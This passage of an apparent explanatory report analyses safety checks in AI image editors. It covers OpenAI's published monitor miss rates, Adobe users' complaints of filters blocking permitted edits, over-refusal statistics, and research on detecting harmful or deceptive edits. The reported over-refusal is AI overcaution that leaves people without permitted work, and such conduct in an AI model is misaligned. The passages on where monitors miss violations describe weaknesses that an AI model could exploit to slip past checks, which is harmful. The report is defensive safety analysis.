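If the errors of the two checks were independent, a picture that slipped past one would be no more likely than any other to slip past the other. The share missed by both would then be the product of the two miss rates:

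(1 − 0.873) × (1 − 0.772) = 0.127 × 0.228 ≈ 0.029

That is 2.9%, or about 20 pictures, but OpenAI found 27, so the errors overlapped somewhat. The prompt check caught 78% of the pictures that the image check caught, but only 69% of those it missed. Some violations are probably subtle in both the wording and the picture. Both checks also enforce the same policies, so a case that the policies cover poorly could get past both.

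The overlap was small, though. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 78% and 69% roughly one time in twenty. OpenAI ran the same test on the model's thinking mode, in which the model reasons and can search the web before it makes a picture. If the two checks' errors had been independent, 12.0% of violating pictures would have passed both, and 12.5% actually did. In both tests, multiplying the two miss rates would have slightly underestimated the share of violating pictures that got through.

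In OpenAI's thinking mode, 0.84% of all images were both unsafe and undetected, nearly the same as the 0.87% in standard mode. OpenAI had trained the thinking mode to turn harmful requests into harmless pictures where possible, so only 6.7% of its images broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in standard mode. The remaining violations were harder to catch, so the checks missed 12.5% of them, compared with 3.9% in standard mode, and the prompt check's recall fell to 47.8%. A filter's recall depends on what the model has already prevented, so recall alone is a poor guide to how safe the whole service is.

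All these figures also depend on the AI grader. If the grader misses some of the same bad pictures as the monitor, those pictures went uncounted and the true recall is lower.

### The September 2026 results

For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI no longer published figures for each check. It reported only whether each adversarial prompt ended in a safe picture, a block, or an unsafe picture that would have reached the user. It tested two new models, Sunburst and Flare, and the older Images 2.0 on the same prompts.

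| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

OpenAI notes that none of the differences in unsafe pictures shown was statistically significant, overall or in any category, so the apparent progress in the last column could be due to chance. It used McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes and measures whether the changes lean one way more than chance would explain. For sexual content, there were few unsafe pictures to compare. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, with four unsafe pictures shown by Images 2.0, two by Flare and one by Sunburst. Even if Sunburst fixed three of the four Images 2.0 failures and added no new ones, three changes would all go the same way by chance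 one time in four, just as three coin tosses would.

The increases in safe pictures and the decreases in blocks were significant for both new models. The models more often turned a bad request into an acceptable picture, which left less for the filters to stop. This hardly applied to sexual content, where preventing unsafe pictures depends almost entirely on the filters. Sunburst made a safe picture for 87.7% of the hate prompts but only 10.4% of the sexual ones, and OpenAI's checks blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts.

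These results aren't comparable with the April ones. Images 2.0 showed unsafe pictures for 1.64% of the September prompts and 0.87% of the April prompts, although it was the same model, so the prompts, the grading or the safeguards around the model must have differed. The percentages also don't describe ordinary use, since OpenAI wrote the prompts to cause violations. Still, if one in every 10,000 of OpenAI's weekly images came from a prompt as adversarial as those in the test, that would be 300,000 attempts a week, and a 1.09% failure rate would let through about 3,300 unsafe pictures.

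### The price of an extra refusal

An extra check can also block permitted requests, and OpenAI measured how often this happened in only one of the three cards, the 2025 addendum. On the outside testers' data, letting the chat model refuse requests cut unsafe output by 1.6 percentage points and raised over-refusal by 8.5 points. If both rates apply to the same number of requests, OpenAI turned away about five permitted requests for each unsafe result it prevented.

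The increase in over-refusal varied widely by subject. For violent, abusive or hateful imagery, the chat model's refusals cut unsafe output from 8.6% to 4.8% but raised over-refusal from 8.3% to 20.5%. For erotic content, they cut unsafe output from 2.9% to 2.1% and raised over-refusal from 8.8% to 11.6%. The chat model seems to have been especially poor at telling a forbidden depiction of violence from a permitted one, a distinction OpenAI itself calls difficult to draw. The newspaper's picture editor would have been among the people most likely to have a legitimate request refused.

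Over-refusal on everyday prompts rose only from 0.4% to 0.7%, but those prompts came without uploaded photos, so the figures are weak evidence of how often an image editor would refuse harmless requests.

### No separate results for edits

Neither of the 2026 cards has separate results for edits of uploaded photos. In September, OpenAI included "image-based requests" in its "Other" category, along with religious satire, compromising depictions of real people and attempts to defeat the safeguards. Sunburst showed unsafe pictures for 1.64% of that category, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of them began with an upload. For the 2025 tests, OpenAI generated thousands of conversations with and without uploaded images, and again published only combined results.

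The April figures could look quite different for edits, because the photo supplies much of an edit's content. The prompt can be short and bland, which gives the prompt check less to go on. As an invented example, suppose the prompt check caught only 30% of violating edits, while the image check still caught 87.3% and their errors were independent. Then 0.127 × 0.70, or 8.9%, would get past both, more than twice the 3.9% that OpenAI measured. A check that reads the photo and prompt together may do much better than 30%. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the April table again for edits alone. Outside testers can't work this out, because they usually see only whether a picture came back, not which check stopped it.

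The risks also grow as editors improve. OpenAI advertises that Images 2.5 is better at preserving the subjects of reference photos, which helps people retouch family portraits but also keeps the victim of an abusive edit recognisable. Google's newer Nano Banana 2.1 makes fewer changes that the user didn't ask for, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*. That should make before-and-after checks easier, since more of the differences will be ones the user requested.

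Wrongful blocks are harder still to assess. An uploaded photo adds content that can trigger a filter, including things the user doesn't want to change, so over-refusal could well be more common for edits than for new pictures. Neither 2026 card reports an over-refusal rate for any kind of request. The figures from March 2025 describe an image generator that OpenAI has since replaced three times.

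## Should a filter judge only the part the AI added?

A company could avoid many wrongful blocks by ignoring the upload and judging only what the AI adds. The photographer could widen the backdrop of her nude portrait, because the AI would add only a strip of studio wall. The company would still block a user who tried to undress a colleague in a photo, since that edit requires the AI to add a naked body.

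### The case for judging the fill

The argument has three steps:

1. A company is responsible for what its model adds to a picture.
2. The user already has everything else in the picture, and keeps it whether or not the company allows the edit.
3. So the supplied context shouldn't count against an edit that adds nothing harmful.

Judging only the added part seems right for the studio wall. A refusal protects nobody, since the photographer keeps the portrait and can extend a plain wall with ordinary software.

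But the conclusion needs a further assumption, that the harm in a picture is the sum of the harm in its parts. If H stands for how harmful something is, the assumption is:

H(composite) = H(supplied context) + H(fill)

If the harm of an edited image is the sum of the harm in the user's part and the harm in the AI's part, the company adds only the latter, and a filter can ignore the rest. This assumption fails for the faked photo of a burning building, because the building and the flames are each harmless on their own but the combination is not.

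### OpenAI's rule for material the user supplies

OpenAI makes much the same argument in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to carry out limited transformations of content the user has directly provided, such as translating, summarising, classifying or correcting grammar, even when the result would ordinarily be off limits. OpenAI reasons that someone who already has the content gains little ability to do harm from a reworked copy, especially when simpler tools could do the same job. It adds that many people have good reasons to ask, such as content moderators who need to label abusive material.

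Under this exception, the model still may not add new disallowed content, sharpen dangerous details or fill in missing parts of the disallowed material, even for a good cause such as research. It also may not look up the material from a link or title, and all OpenAI's other policies still apply. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a summary of an earlier version, lists only sexual content involving minors as material the model may not transform at all.

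The rule therefore compares the output with the input, allowing sensitive material that was in the input and forbidding any that is new.

OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since. Its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to this exception in the updates of December 2025 and August 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a larger revision on 29 October 2026, which reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. He also discusses a new risk taxonomy, so the categories this exception depends on may have changed. Every version is better evidence of what OpenAI wants than of what its products do, since OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes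 the Spec as partly a target.

### From text to photographs of people

The tasks OpenAI lists in the 2025 exception all concern text, although its limits on erotica and gore also cover images. The exception's reasoning works for some photo edits but not others.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, and the model should comply. This is other people's private information, but anyone with the directory can already call everyone in it, so the spreadsheet only saves time. Cropping or brightening a photo is similar. Nudification is different because it gives the user a nude picture that he didn't have and that the person shown never posed for.

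The ban on filling in missing parts carries over well to photographs. An editor that removes clothes has to invent the body underneath. The same goes for an edit that replaces a censored area of a photo with invented detail, or that extends a nude portrait downwards from the shoulders. All three would break the rule if OpenAI applied it to images. The purpose of the rule gives no reason to forbid adding the strip of studio wall, which isn't disallowed content. A very literal reading might still forbid it, because the wall is also invented and so isn't "drawn from the user's own input".

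OpenAI also tells the model to assume that users have the rights to what they upload, since its terms of use forbid violating other people's rights. It leaves misuse mainly to safeguards outside the model, because the model often lacks the context to judge it. The assumption is reasonable for someone's own essay but much weaker for a photo of another person. On X, users could ask Grok to edit photos in strangers' posts, so having a photo to edit was no evidence that the person in it had consented.

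Even an edit that adds nothing can hurt the person shown. Suppose a man uploads a real intimate photo of his former partner, which she never agreed to let him share, and asks for a sharper copy. He already has the photo, but much of the harm to her would come from other people seeing it and recognising her, and a sharper copy makes that easier. OpenAI evidently doesn't think that already having such a photo makes the request acceptable. In the same document, it discusses allowing more adult content while "drawing a hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

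### When neither part is harmful alone

Nudification combines nudity in the fill with a recognisable face in the supplied context:

| What the filter examines | Sexual | Recognisable person | NCII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded photo | No | Yes | No |
| Fill alone | Yes | No | No |
| Composite, made without consent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A filter that looked for NCII in the upload and the fill separately would find it in neither.

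A service that bans all nudity could still catch this edit by checking only the fill. That check fails when the fill is something the service normally allows. A clothing shop may want to put a bikini on a computer-generated model, but putting the same bikini on a colleague's staff photo is the kind of abuse that flooded X in January. A filter that checks only the fill can't distinguish the two edits, so the service has to ban bikinis for everyone or allow them in the colleague's photo.

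Judging the fill alone can also block harmless edits. Many policies allow a gun in a museum case but not in a threatening scene. If a museum asks an AI editor to add an antique pistol to a picture of an empty display case, the fill shows only a gun, because the glass and label that make it acceptable are in the picture the museum supplied.

Judging only the added part is also hard in practice, because editors that redraw the whole picture produce no separate fill. Even with an exact cutout, a classifier trained on whole pictures could have trouble identifying an isolated patch of skin, which might belong to a shoulder or a thigh.

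### How well filters notice a small change

SafeEditBench, a benchmark from researchers at Fudan University and Tencent, contains pairs of pictures that differ mainly in the part that breaks a rule. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues started with unsafe pictures from an existing test set covering nine kinds of harm. They used Google's Nano Banana to make a safe version of each, changing as little as possible. One kind of edit replaces a weapon with a camera. The benchmark is small, and the paper gives its size as 128 images in one place and 62 pairs in another.

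The researchers made each pair by editing an unsafe picture to make it safe, but the edit can also be reversed. Changing the camera back into a weapon would make the picture unsafe again, while the person, room and lighting stayed the same. A filter that relies on the general look of a scene would miss the difference.

People then labelled every picture under five policies, from L1, the most permissive, to L5, the strictest. Under L1 every picture counts as safe, even one that depicts self-harm. L2 allows historical and educational displays of firearms. L3 and L4 are close to mainstream expectations. L5 forbids even an ordinary embrace, and 59% of the pictures violate it.

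Each model received one picture and one written policy at a time and had to answer "safe" or "unsafe". For L2 to L5, the scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. F1 doesn't work for L1, which has no violations to find, so the L1 column shows the percentage of correct answers.

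| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (general-purpose) | 47 | 21 | 37 | 71 | 70 |
| GLM-4V-9B (general-purpose) | 0 | 15 | 28 | 68 | 73 |
| Llama Guard | 100 | 0 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma2 | 45 | 6 | 14 | 37 | 51 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 16 | 14 | 33 | 66 | 52 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 49 | 17 | 32 | 66 | 65 |
| The researchers' filter, trained on edited pairs | 54 | 23 | 36 | 73 | 66 |

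The results are poor. No model in this comparison scored above 38 under L3, although Piao and colleagues describe the models as performing well under L3 and L4. The four specialised filters in the middle of the table mostly did worse than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is not a dedicated safety filter.

Some of the better scores are also less impressive than they look, because a filter can earn them without being able to tell a weapon from a camera. A filter that called every picture unsafe would have an F1 of 74 under L5, with 100% recall and 59% precision. GLM-4V-9B had the highest L5 score in the comparison, at 73, but it may simply have been flagging nearly everything, since it called every picture unsafe under L1. Llama Guard went the other way, with a perfect score under L1 but zero under three of the other policies, where it caught no violations.

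QwenGuard-7B made the same mistake under L2 when it flagged a firearm in a museum exhibit, which the policy expressly allows. The model had the whole image and the written rule, but still based its decision on the object.

The researchers made more pairs in the same way and trained their filter on them. It scored higher under all five policies than a version trained on the unedited pictures. The gain was about 10 points under L1 and between 1 and 3 under the others, which is small for a test of this size. The method also carries a risk. The AI-edited picture in these pairs is the safe one, so a filter could learn to treat traces of AI editing as a sign of safety. That would be a problem in an image editor, where every picture the filter checks has such traces.

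### Comparing the picture before and after

A before-and-after check keeps the sound part of the argument, that a user shouldn't be refused an edit over something the edit didn't affect. It drops the assumption that harm adds up. Instead of H(fill), it estimates:

H(composite) − H(upload)

The two approaches give the same result for the studio wall but not for the burning building, because the composite includes the harm of combining the flames with the building. The check also doesn't have to locate the fill, so it can work with editors that redraw the whole image.

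The simplest version runs the same classifier on the original and edited pictures and subtracts the first score from the second. All scores and limits in the table below are invented. The scores measure nudity for the two edits of people and violence for the other two. One filter blocks any finished picture that scores above 0.50, and the other flags any edit that raises the score by more than 0.20.

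| Edit | Upload | Finished picture | Change | Fixed limit of 0.50 | Rise limit of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the backdrop of a nude portrait | 0.62 | 0.60 | −0.02 | Blocks | Allows |
| Put a clothed colleague in underwear | 0.05 | 0.45 | +0.40 | Allows | Flags |
| Blur the wounded in a war photo | 0.80 | 0.55 | −0.25 | Blocks | Allows |
| Add a fire to a real building | 0.02 | 0.06 | +0.04 | Allows | Allows |

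The fixed limit gets the first three edits wrong, and the rise limit gets them right. Neither catches the fake fire, because the classifier gives a burning building a low violence score. Catching it would require a model that can compare both pictures and detect that a real place now appears to be on fire.

Subtraction cancels some of a classifier's mistakes. If the classifier scores every beach photo 0.30 too high, the error is in both scores and disappears from the difference. Random errors don't cancel. If each score is typically off by 0.05, and the two errors are independent, the difference is typically off by 0.05 × √2, or about 0.07. The rise limit has to be well above 0.07, or the check will flag edits in which the AI redrew the picture slightly and changed nothing that matters.

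A classifier that can't detect small changes is a worse problem. If it gives the picture with the camera and the picture with the weapon the same score, the difference is zero and the edit passes. The weak SafeEditBench results suggest that before-and-after checks may also miss harmful edits, although SafeEditBench tested single pictures, not comparisons.

Scores also have a ceiling. A nude portrait might start at 0.95 out of 1, so an edit that made it far more explicit could add at most 0.05. A company can reduce the problem by scoring nudity and sexual activity separately, or by having a model describe what the edit added instead of relying on one number.

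### Several edits and several photos

People often edit a picture in stages, and AI image editors are getting better at handling this. OpenAI advertises Images 2.5 as following instructions more reliably over several rounds. After several rounds, it is unclear which earlier version a filter should compare the result with to identify what the AI added.

Suppose three edits raise a photo's nudity score from 0.05 to 0.18, then 0.31, then 0.45. No single edit adds more than 0.14, so a check that compares each version only with the previous one would allow all three. A check that compares each version with the first upload would flag the second edit, because the score has risen by 0.26 by then.

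The first upload is also the fairer baseline for honest users. The newspaper's picture editor blurs the wounded, which lowers the violence score from 0.80 to 0.55. She then finds the blur too heavy and asks for a lighter one, which raises the score to 0.78. A filter that compared this version with the previous one would flag the rise of 0.23, even though the picture still scores slightly lower than the photo she first uploaded.

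The drawback is that the company has to keep the original photo, or at least its scores, for as long as the user is editing. Scores alone take up less space and reveal less about the people in the photo, but a model that compares the pictures directly needs the photo itself.

When an edit combines several uploads, the change in nudity score can be a poor measure of harm. Swapping someone's face onto a nude photo of another person barely changes the score, but it creates NCII of the person whose face was added. It is better to compare each recognisable person in the result with the photo that supplied their face. If they were clothed in that photo and are naked in the result, the edit has sexualised them, whichever upload the body came from. The filter has to match faces between pictures to do this, but it doesn't need anyone's name.

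### Existing uses of the comparison

*UniSAFE* and the Grok study by Fontana and colleagues already compare pictures in this way. In the Grok study, a human annotator rejected 42% of the AI model's flags. The model also had to work out what the user had asked for and whether the person was real, so the comparison can't explain all of those errors. Still, a company that automatically blocked whatever the model flagged would have made many mistakes.

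Among the commercial systems described earlier, Midjourney's comes closest to judging only what the AI added, since its moderator receives both the uploads and the result. Midjourney hasn't said whether the moderator measures the change between them or considers everything together.

SafeEditBench could be adapted to test before-and-after checks with little extra work. A good check should flag an edit that turns the safe picture in a pair into the unsafe one, and allow the reverse edit. The test would also need pairs in which a sensitive picture stays just as sensitive, like the portrait with the wider backdrop, because before-and-after checks are supposed to keep filters from wrongly refusing those edits.

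A filter should reject some uploads however little the edit changes, most clearly child sexual abuse material. The former partner's intimate photo is harder to judge. A before-and-after check would let a sharper copy through, because it shows the same woman with no more nudity than the original. The upload itself may also look exactly like a photo that its subject was happy to share.

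## Should a filter judge the whole finished picture?

A company could also judge only the finished picture, by the same rules it applies to pictures made from text. The portrait with the wider backdrop would then count as a nude, however little the AI had added. An output check works this way whenever the company doesn't also give it the uploaded picture.

### Why the composite matters

People see and share the finished picture. Someone who comes across a fake nude of a colleague doesn't see the AI-generated part on its own or the original staff photo.

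The composite can also reveal harm that neither the upload nor the request contains. *UniSAFE* includes editing tests in which the photo and the instruction were each harmless and only the result broke the rules. GPT-5 produced a harmful picture in 29.0% of them and Gemini 2.5 in 51.6%. With text-only requests for the same outcomes, the rates were 26.4% and 44.0%. Newer models have replaced both, so the rates are dated, but a check that examines the photo and the words separately would still struggle with such requests.

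OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that harmless-sounding prompts could produce forbidden pictures, and that prompts the text filter marked as unsafe could produce safe ones. OpenAI therefore also ran a classifier on every finished picture.

An output check is also simple to run. The company can use one filter for both new pictures and edits, and it doesn't need a mask, a stored upload or an estimate of which pixels changed.

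### Small areas and odd combinations

A filter that judges the whole finished picture can still miss a small offensive area. OpenAI found that its DALL·E 3 classifier struggled when only a small area was offensive, which may well be the case after an edit. To train the classifier, OpenAI took 100,000 acceptable pictures and replaced a patch covering 20% of each with a racy picture. It also made copies with a harmless picture in the same patch, because the classifier could otherwise have learned to flag any picture with a patch.

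The classifier originally caught 31 of 64 hard test pictures, many of which had small offensive areas. It caught 41 after the new training, and 50 once OpenAI had it score three parts of each picture and keep the highest score. The false alarm rate on a separate test set hardly changed, but it was already high, at about one acceptable picture in ten.

Some combinations are harmful only to someone who understands what they mean. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tested sets of pictures that were harmless separately but harmful together, with each set joined into a single image. Moderation services from OpenAI, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent caught between 10% and 30% of the harmful sets. Three general-purpose models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, caught between 59% and 71%. They also wrongly flagged 9–10% of the harmless sets, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's moderation service.

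### Blocked for what the photo already showed

Adobe Photoshop users have complained for years about blocks caused by something already in their photo. Photoshop's Generative Fill tool does inpainting, and its Generative Expand does outpainting.

The Adobe forum thread *P: Generated images violate user guidelines* (2023) began in May with a picture of a woman in a bunny costume. Photoshop completed one of the costume's ears but blocked a request to extend the picture down over her stockinged legs. By September 2025 the thread had 1,389 replies and about 292,500 views.

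Later complaints are similar. In Adobe's follow-up thread *Updates to issues encountered while generating images (User Guidelines Violations)* (2023), users said the filter blocked holiday photos with a swimsuit anywhere in the frame and a picture of a daughter's birthday party. Someone who works in archaeology in Rome wrote that it treated ancient sculptures as nudity. *Generative AI Restrictions on Portraits in Lightroom/Photoshop iPad* (LB Photography xoxo, 2026) describes a portrait of a model draped in a sheet, with only her shoulders bare. The software wouldn't lengthen her hair or even add a vase of flowers to the background.

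In October 2023, a user reported in *Generative Fill Guidelines and Censoring* that Generative Fill refused to replace a low-cut shirt in an old family photo but included a bikini when it generated a beach picture from scratch. If Adobe had applied one standard to all finished pictures, the beach picture should have been more likely to fail than the edited family photo.

Adobe accepted early on that its filters were too strict. On 7 November 2023 it made them less sensitive and told users to expect fewer errors when working on or near skin. Complaints continued, however. In *Photoshop version 26.0 and the Generative fill* (2024), a user whose swimwear photos failed after an October 2024 update quoted Adobe's support staff as replying, "It's how the firefly was designed." (Firefly is Adobe's family of image models.) In February 2026 an Adobe community manager told LB Photography xoxo that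 users can't adjust the filter, and spoke of "false positives".

Adobe has changed the models behind the tools. Adobe's *Photoshop Beta expands Generative Fill* (2025) announced a choice of models from several companies. In April 2026 Adobe began replacing its own older model in both tools. Bali's notice of the change, *Firefly Image 3 Retirement* (2026), doesn't mention the filter. In March 2026 a fashion photographer, JoseLFashionPhoto (2026), complained in *New Generative Expand too restrictive* that the latest version blocked more than the previous one. It also gave no message, so a block looked like a crash.

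Adobe's written rules don't forbid most of these photos. Its user guidelines, updated in May (Adobe, 2026), ban creating pornography or explicit nudity but don't mention swimwear or bare shoulders, so blocking a beach photo looks like over-refusal. The nude portrait is less clear, because widening the backdrop of an existing nude may or may not count as creating one under the guidelines.

We can't tell from these complaints how often Adobe's filter is wrong. People whose edits are blocked are much more likely to post about it than people whose edits succeed, and nobody outside Adobe knows how many edits went through. Users also can't see the picture the filter withheld. OpenAI found that an early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes sexualised people, especially women, in response to innocent prompts. Photoshop could do the same when it generates the lower half of a cropped photo, and blocking the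 result would then be correct, but this is unlikely to explain the vase of flowers.

The complaints also don't show which check caused the block. Adobe says it may review both inputs and results. A forum volunteer noted in *firefly promotes that violate their guidelines. WHY?* (2025) that Firefly could in theory reject one of its own pictures if someone uploaded it again, because the generator and the filter aren't fully consistent with each other.

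A developer made a similar complaint on OpenAI's forum in 2025. The developer said OpenAI's image generator would make a new picture of someone in a bikini but often rejected uploaded photos of people in shorts, whatever the requested change. The developer argued that OpenAI judged the output rather than the edit, so a man couldn't remove a stranger from a holiday photo if his girlfriend's shins were showing. Another user called parts of this speculation, because OpenAI keeps the details of its checks secret, but agreed that uploads faced a high threshold.

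Stricter rules for photos of real people make sense when a user asks to edit a photo to undress his girlfriend, but not when he asks to remove a stranger from it.

### How wrong blocks add up

Yang and colleagues have measured how often editors refuse harmless requests, in tests that turn on what the user intends. Even a low rate causes many wrong blocks on a large service. Suppose people make a million edits, and 1% of them, or 10,000, break the rules. The filter has 96% recall and wrongly flags 1% of harmless edits:

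correct blocks = 0.96 × 10,000 = 9,600

wrong blocks = 0.01 × 990,000 = 9,900

Precision is only 49%, meaning more than half of the blocked edits are harmless. Raising recall to 100% would stop another 400 violations, while halving the false-alarm rate would spare 4,950 harmless edits.

Wrong blocks are also unlikely to be spread evenly among users. A swimwear photographer's pictures all contain swimwear, so a filter that reacts to it will stop her repeatedly. One Adobe customer had sent in 165 reports of blocked images by March 2025. If the filter wrongly blocked a random 1% of harmless edits, a customer would have to make about 16,500 of them for 165 to be blocked.

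### Photos of women and photos of men

Many of the complaints are about pictures of women. In *The generative fill is almost useless now after 2025 update* (2024), a photographer said Photoshop rejected every client photo with a woman in it, even when the job was to remove an eye bag. Others had trouble with photos of shirtless men.

*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) measured the difference in three classifiers by running them on two sets of photos assumed to be free of sexual content, so every flag counted as a mistake. The sets were GCC, which was gathered automatically from the web, and MSCOCO, a research collection of labelled photos. The table gives the share of pictures each classifier wrongly flagged.

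| Classifier | GCC, women | GCC, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The gap in flagging rates between women and men depends heavily on the classifier. CLIP-distance, the safety checker supplied with Stable Diffusion 1.5, flagged photos of women and men at almost the same rate on MSCOCO. CLIP-classifier flagged photos of women 28 times as often as photos of men on GCC. Many of the women it flagged were eating, playing sport or posing for the camera.

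Some of the gap may come from clothing, since women's photos on the web may show more skin and Leu and colleagues didn't control for this. But they also mapped which pixels drove each decision, and for CLIP-classifier those pixels were concentrated on faces, particularly women's. In one photo they were on a woman's face, although a man right beside her had much more bare skin.

On MSCOCO, CLIP-classifier wrongly flagged women's photos 6.4 times as often as men's. If the filter in the million-edit example had the same ratio, and the harmless edits were split evenly between women's and men's photos, about 8,600 of the 9,900 wrongly blocked edits would be of women's photos.

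An investigation carried by the Pulitzer Center, a journalism organisation, found a similar bias in algorithms that social media platforms seem to use to limit the reach of "racy" pictures. Training data may be one cause. When OpenAI removed sexual images from DALL·E 3's training data, it found women over-represented among the removed images. It attributed this partly to what people post online and partly to biases its filter may have learned. It then relaxed its broad filters and relied more on narrow ones, such as those for graphic sexual content.

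Newer filters don't reliably remove the gap between pictures of men and women, and some reverse it. *Architecture Matters* (Zawadzka and Głomb, 2026) used GCC photos to compare older classifiers with models that explain their decisions in words. Two models were stricter with pictures of men and two with pictures of women. A company therefore has to test its own filter rather than assume that a more capable model is fairer.

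### Fakes with nothing offensive in them

The fire added to a real building is the opposite case. A filter that judges the finished picture passes it, because detecting the deception requires the original photo or knowledge of what happened that day.

Such fakes also get past tools built to detect AI images. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) includes a photo of a Mumbai flyover to which someone had added a bus that seemed stuck where the lanes narrow. Of 24 detector configurations, 20 classified this picture as real, and 16 did the same for a fabricated disaster scene. These are individual examples, and according to the benchmark, a detector can do well overall and still fail on particular fakes.

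*Seeing the Edit* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on instruction edits made with Google's Nano Banana. It measured AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random edited picture as more suspicious than a random authentic one. Guessing scores 50%, and no existing detector it tested scored above 58%. After training on Nano Banana's edits, a small model scored 93% and specialised forensic detectors scored 99–100%.

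The trained detectors had mostly learned to recognise the editor, Nano Banana. They flagged its output even when the researchers had undone the edit, because the editor redraws the whole picture and leaves faint traces everywhere. Their scores fell to between 41% and 70% on another editor's changes to the same photos.

This kind of detection is little help to the company that runs the editor, which already knows that its AI changed the picture. The company needs to know whether the change could mislead people, and the finished picture is often not enough to tell. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a model to name the most plausible purpose of an edit, such as misinformation or decoration. On familiar types of edit, the model was right 64% of the time, compared with 59% for always giving the most common answer. On new types, it did no better than always giving the most common answer.

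Some deceptions depend on a single detail. *MIC* (2026) studies news pictures in which AI has replaced a detail, such as a flag or a sign, with a plausible but wrong alternative. The changes were designed so that viewers would need knowledge of the world to notice them. A filter would need the same knowledge, which it may not have for breaking news.

A before-and-after check could show that the flames are new, but not whether they are for a hoax or a film storyboard. Adobe's guidelines forbid users to "disseminate" deceptive content that could cause real-world harm, but users share a picture after the output check has finished. Posting can do damage quickly. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) cites an Associated Press report on a fake Pentagon explosion and the stock market.

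A company can also withhold the edit where people expect to see the truth, as Google did when it removed image generation from Google Earth. Otherwise it can allow the edit and label the result.

### What labels and watermarks can show

Content Credentials are records attached to a picture that describe where it came from and how someone changed it. Adobe says it may attach them to anything that its AI features create or modify, and it forbids users to remove them. A watermark serves a similar purpose but is a pattern in the pixels themselves that software can detect and people usually can't see. When a website re-saves the file, a watermark is more likely to survive than a record stored alongside the pixels.

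A label can tell a viewer that AI had a part in the picture, but that alone is little help in deciding whether to believe it. A family beach photo with a stranger removed and a photo of a building with fire added could carry the same label, although only the added fire is likely to mislead anyone about something important. If labels appear on every small retouch, people may stop paying attention to them.

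A missing label means even less. Adobe only says that it "may" attach one, and plenty of editors attach none.

A record that included the original photo would be much more informative, because anyone could see that the building wasn't on fire. But it would also bring back whatever the user had good reason to take out, such as the stranger on the beach or the faces of the wounded that the newspaper had blurred.

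### Repairing the picture instead of refusing

When an output check finds a problem, the system can generate a milder picture instead of refusing. In 2023, when DALL·E 3's classifier detected a racy picture, OpenAI's system ran the prompt again and used the classifier to steer the model towards something milder. On prompts chosen to provoke unrequested racy pictures, the rate of such pictures fell to 0.7%.

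Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SafeEditor*, trained a model to repair unsafe pictures. The model receives the prompt and the finished picture, describes in words what is wrong, and makes a slightly altered version. It then examines that version and repeats the process until it finds nothing left to change. In one training example, a nude figure is partly clothed after the first round and fully dressed after the second.

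The researchers compared SafeEditor with four filters on three sets of prompts. The filters wrongly rejected between 0.8% and 38% of acceptable results, and SafeEditor between 0% and 0.35%. The comparison favors SafeEditor, because the researchers counted a picture as rejected only if it still failed SafeEditor's check after three rounds. If SafeEditor needlessly altered an acceptable picture and the new version passed, that didn't count as an error, although the user would have received something they hadn't asked for.

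In another test, with harmful prompts and an old image model, repair raised the share of safe pictures from 85.3% to 94.4%, but more than a third of the unsafe pictures remained. A method that changes the prompt instead reached 96.9%, but its pictures matched the users' requests much less closely.

Zhang and colleagues tested only newly generated pictures. In an edit, the part that SafeEditor would change may come from the user's own picture. The photographer who asked for a wider backdrop could find that SafeEditor had added a dress to her model, which is arguably worse than an error message.

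Repairs can also change people who have nothing to do with the problem. *ReVision* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows an example in which an existing editing method was supposed to dress a nude woman but also altered the clothed man next to her. The paper's own system first locates the person or object that breaks the rules and confines the repair to that area. In crowded scenes, this cut unwanted changes to the background by about two-thirds on a standard measure of visual difference. In a human study, the share of unacceptable content that viewers could still recognise fell from 96% to 10%.

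Singh and colleagues also built their benchmark from generated pictures, but repairing only the unsafe part of a picture would suit edits well. If the AI removed the stranger from the beach photo and put a half-naked swimmer in the gap, the company could repaint the gap and leave the family unchanged. The filter would detect nothing wrong with the fake fire, so it would not trigger a repair.

In the colleague's case, a repair that put her clothes back would return something close to the photo the man uploaded. That protects her from this picture, but the company should still record the attempt. If it turned each request into a harmless picture and kept no record, it would have no way to find repeat abusers like those on X.

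## Can a filter judge what the user intends?

A company can learn about a user from a record of past attempts, but seldom from a single finished picture. It could go further and judge requests mainly by the user's aim. This ought to help where judging the fill or the composite fails. The newspaper's picture editor wants to make a violent photo milder, so her request should pass however bloody the photo is. The filter should refuse a hoaxer who wants to add a fire to a photo of a real building, but allow a film-maker to add the same fire for a storyboard.

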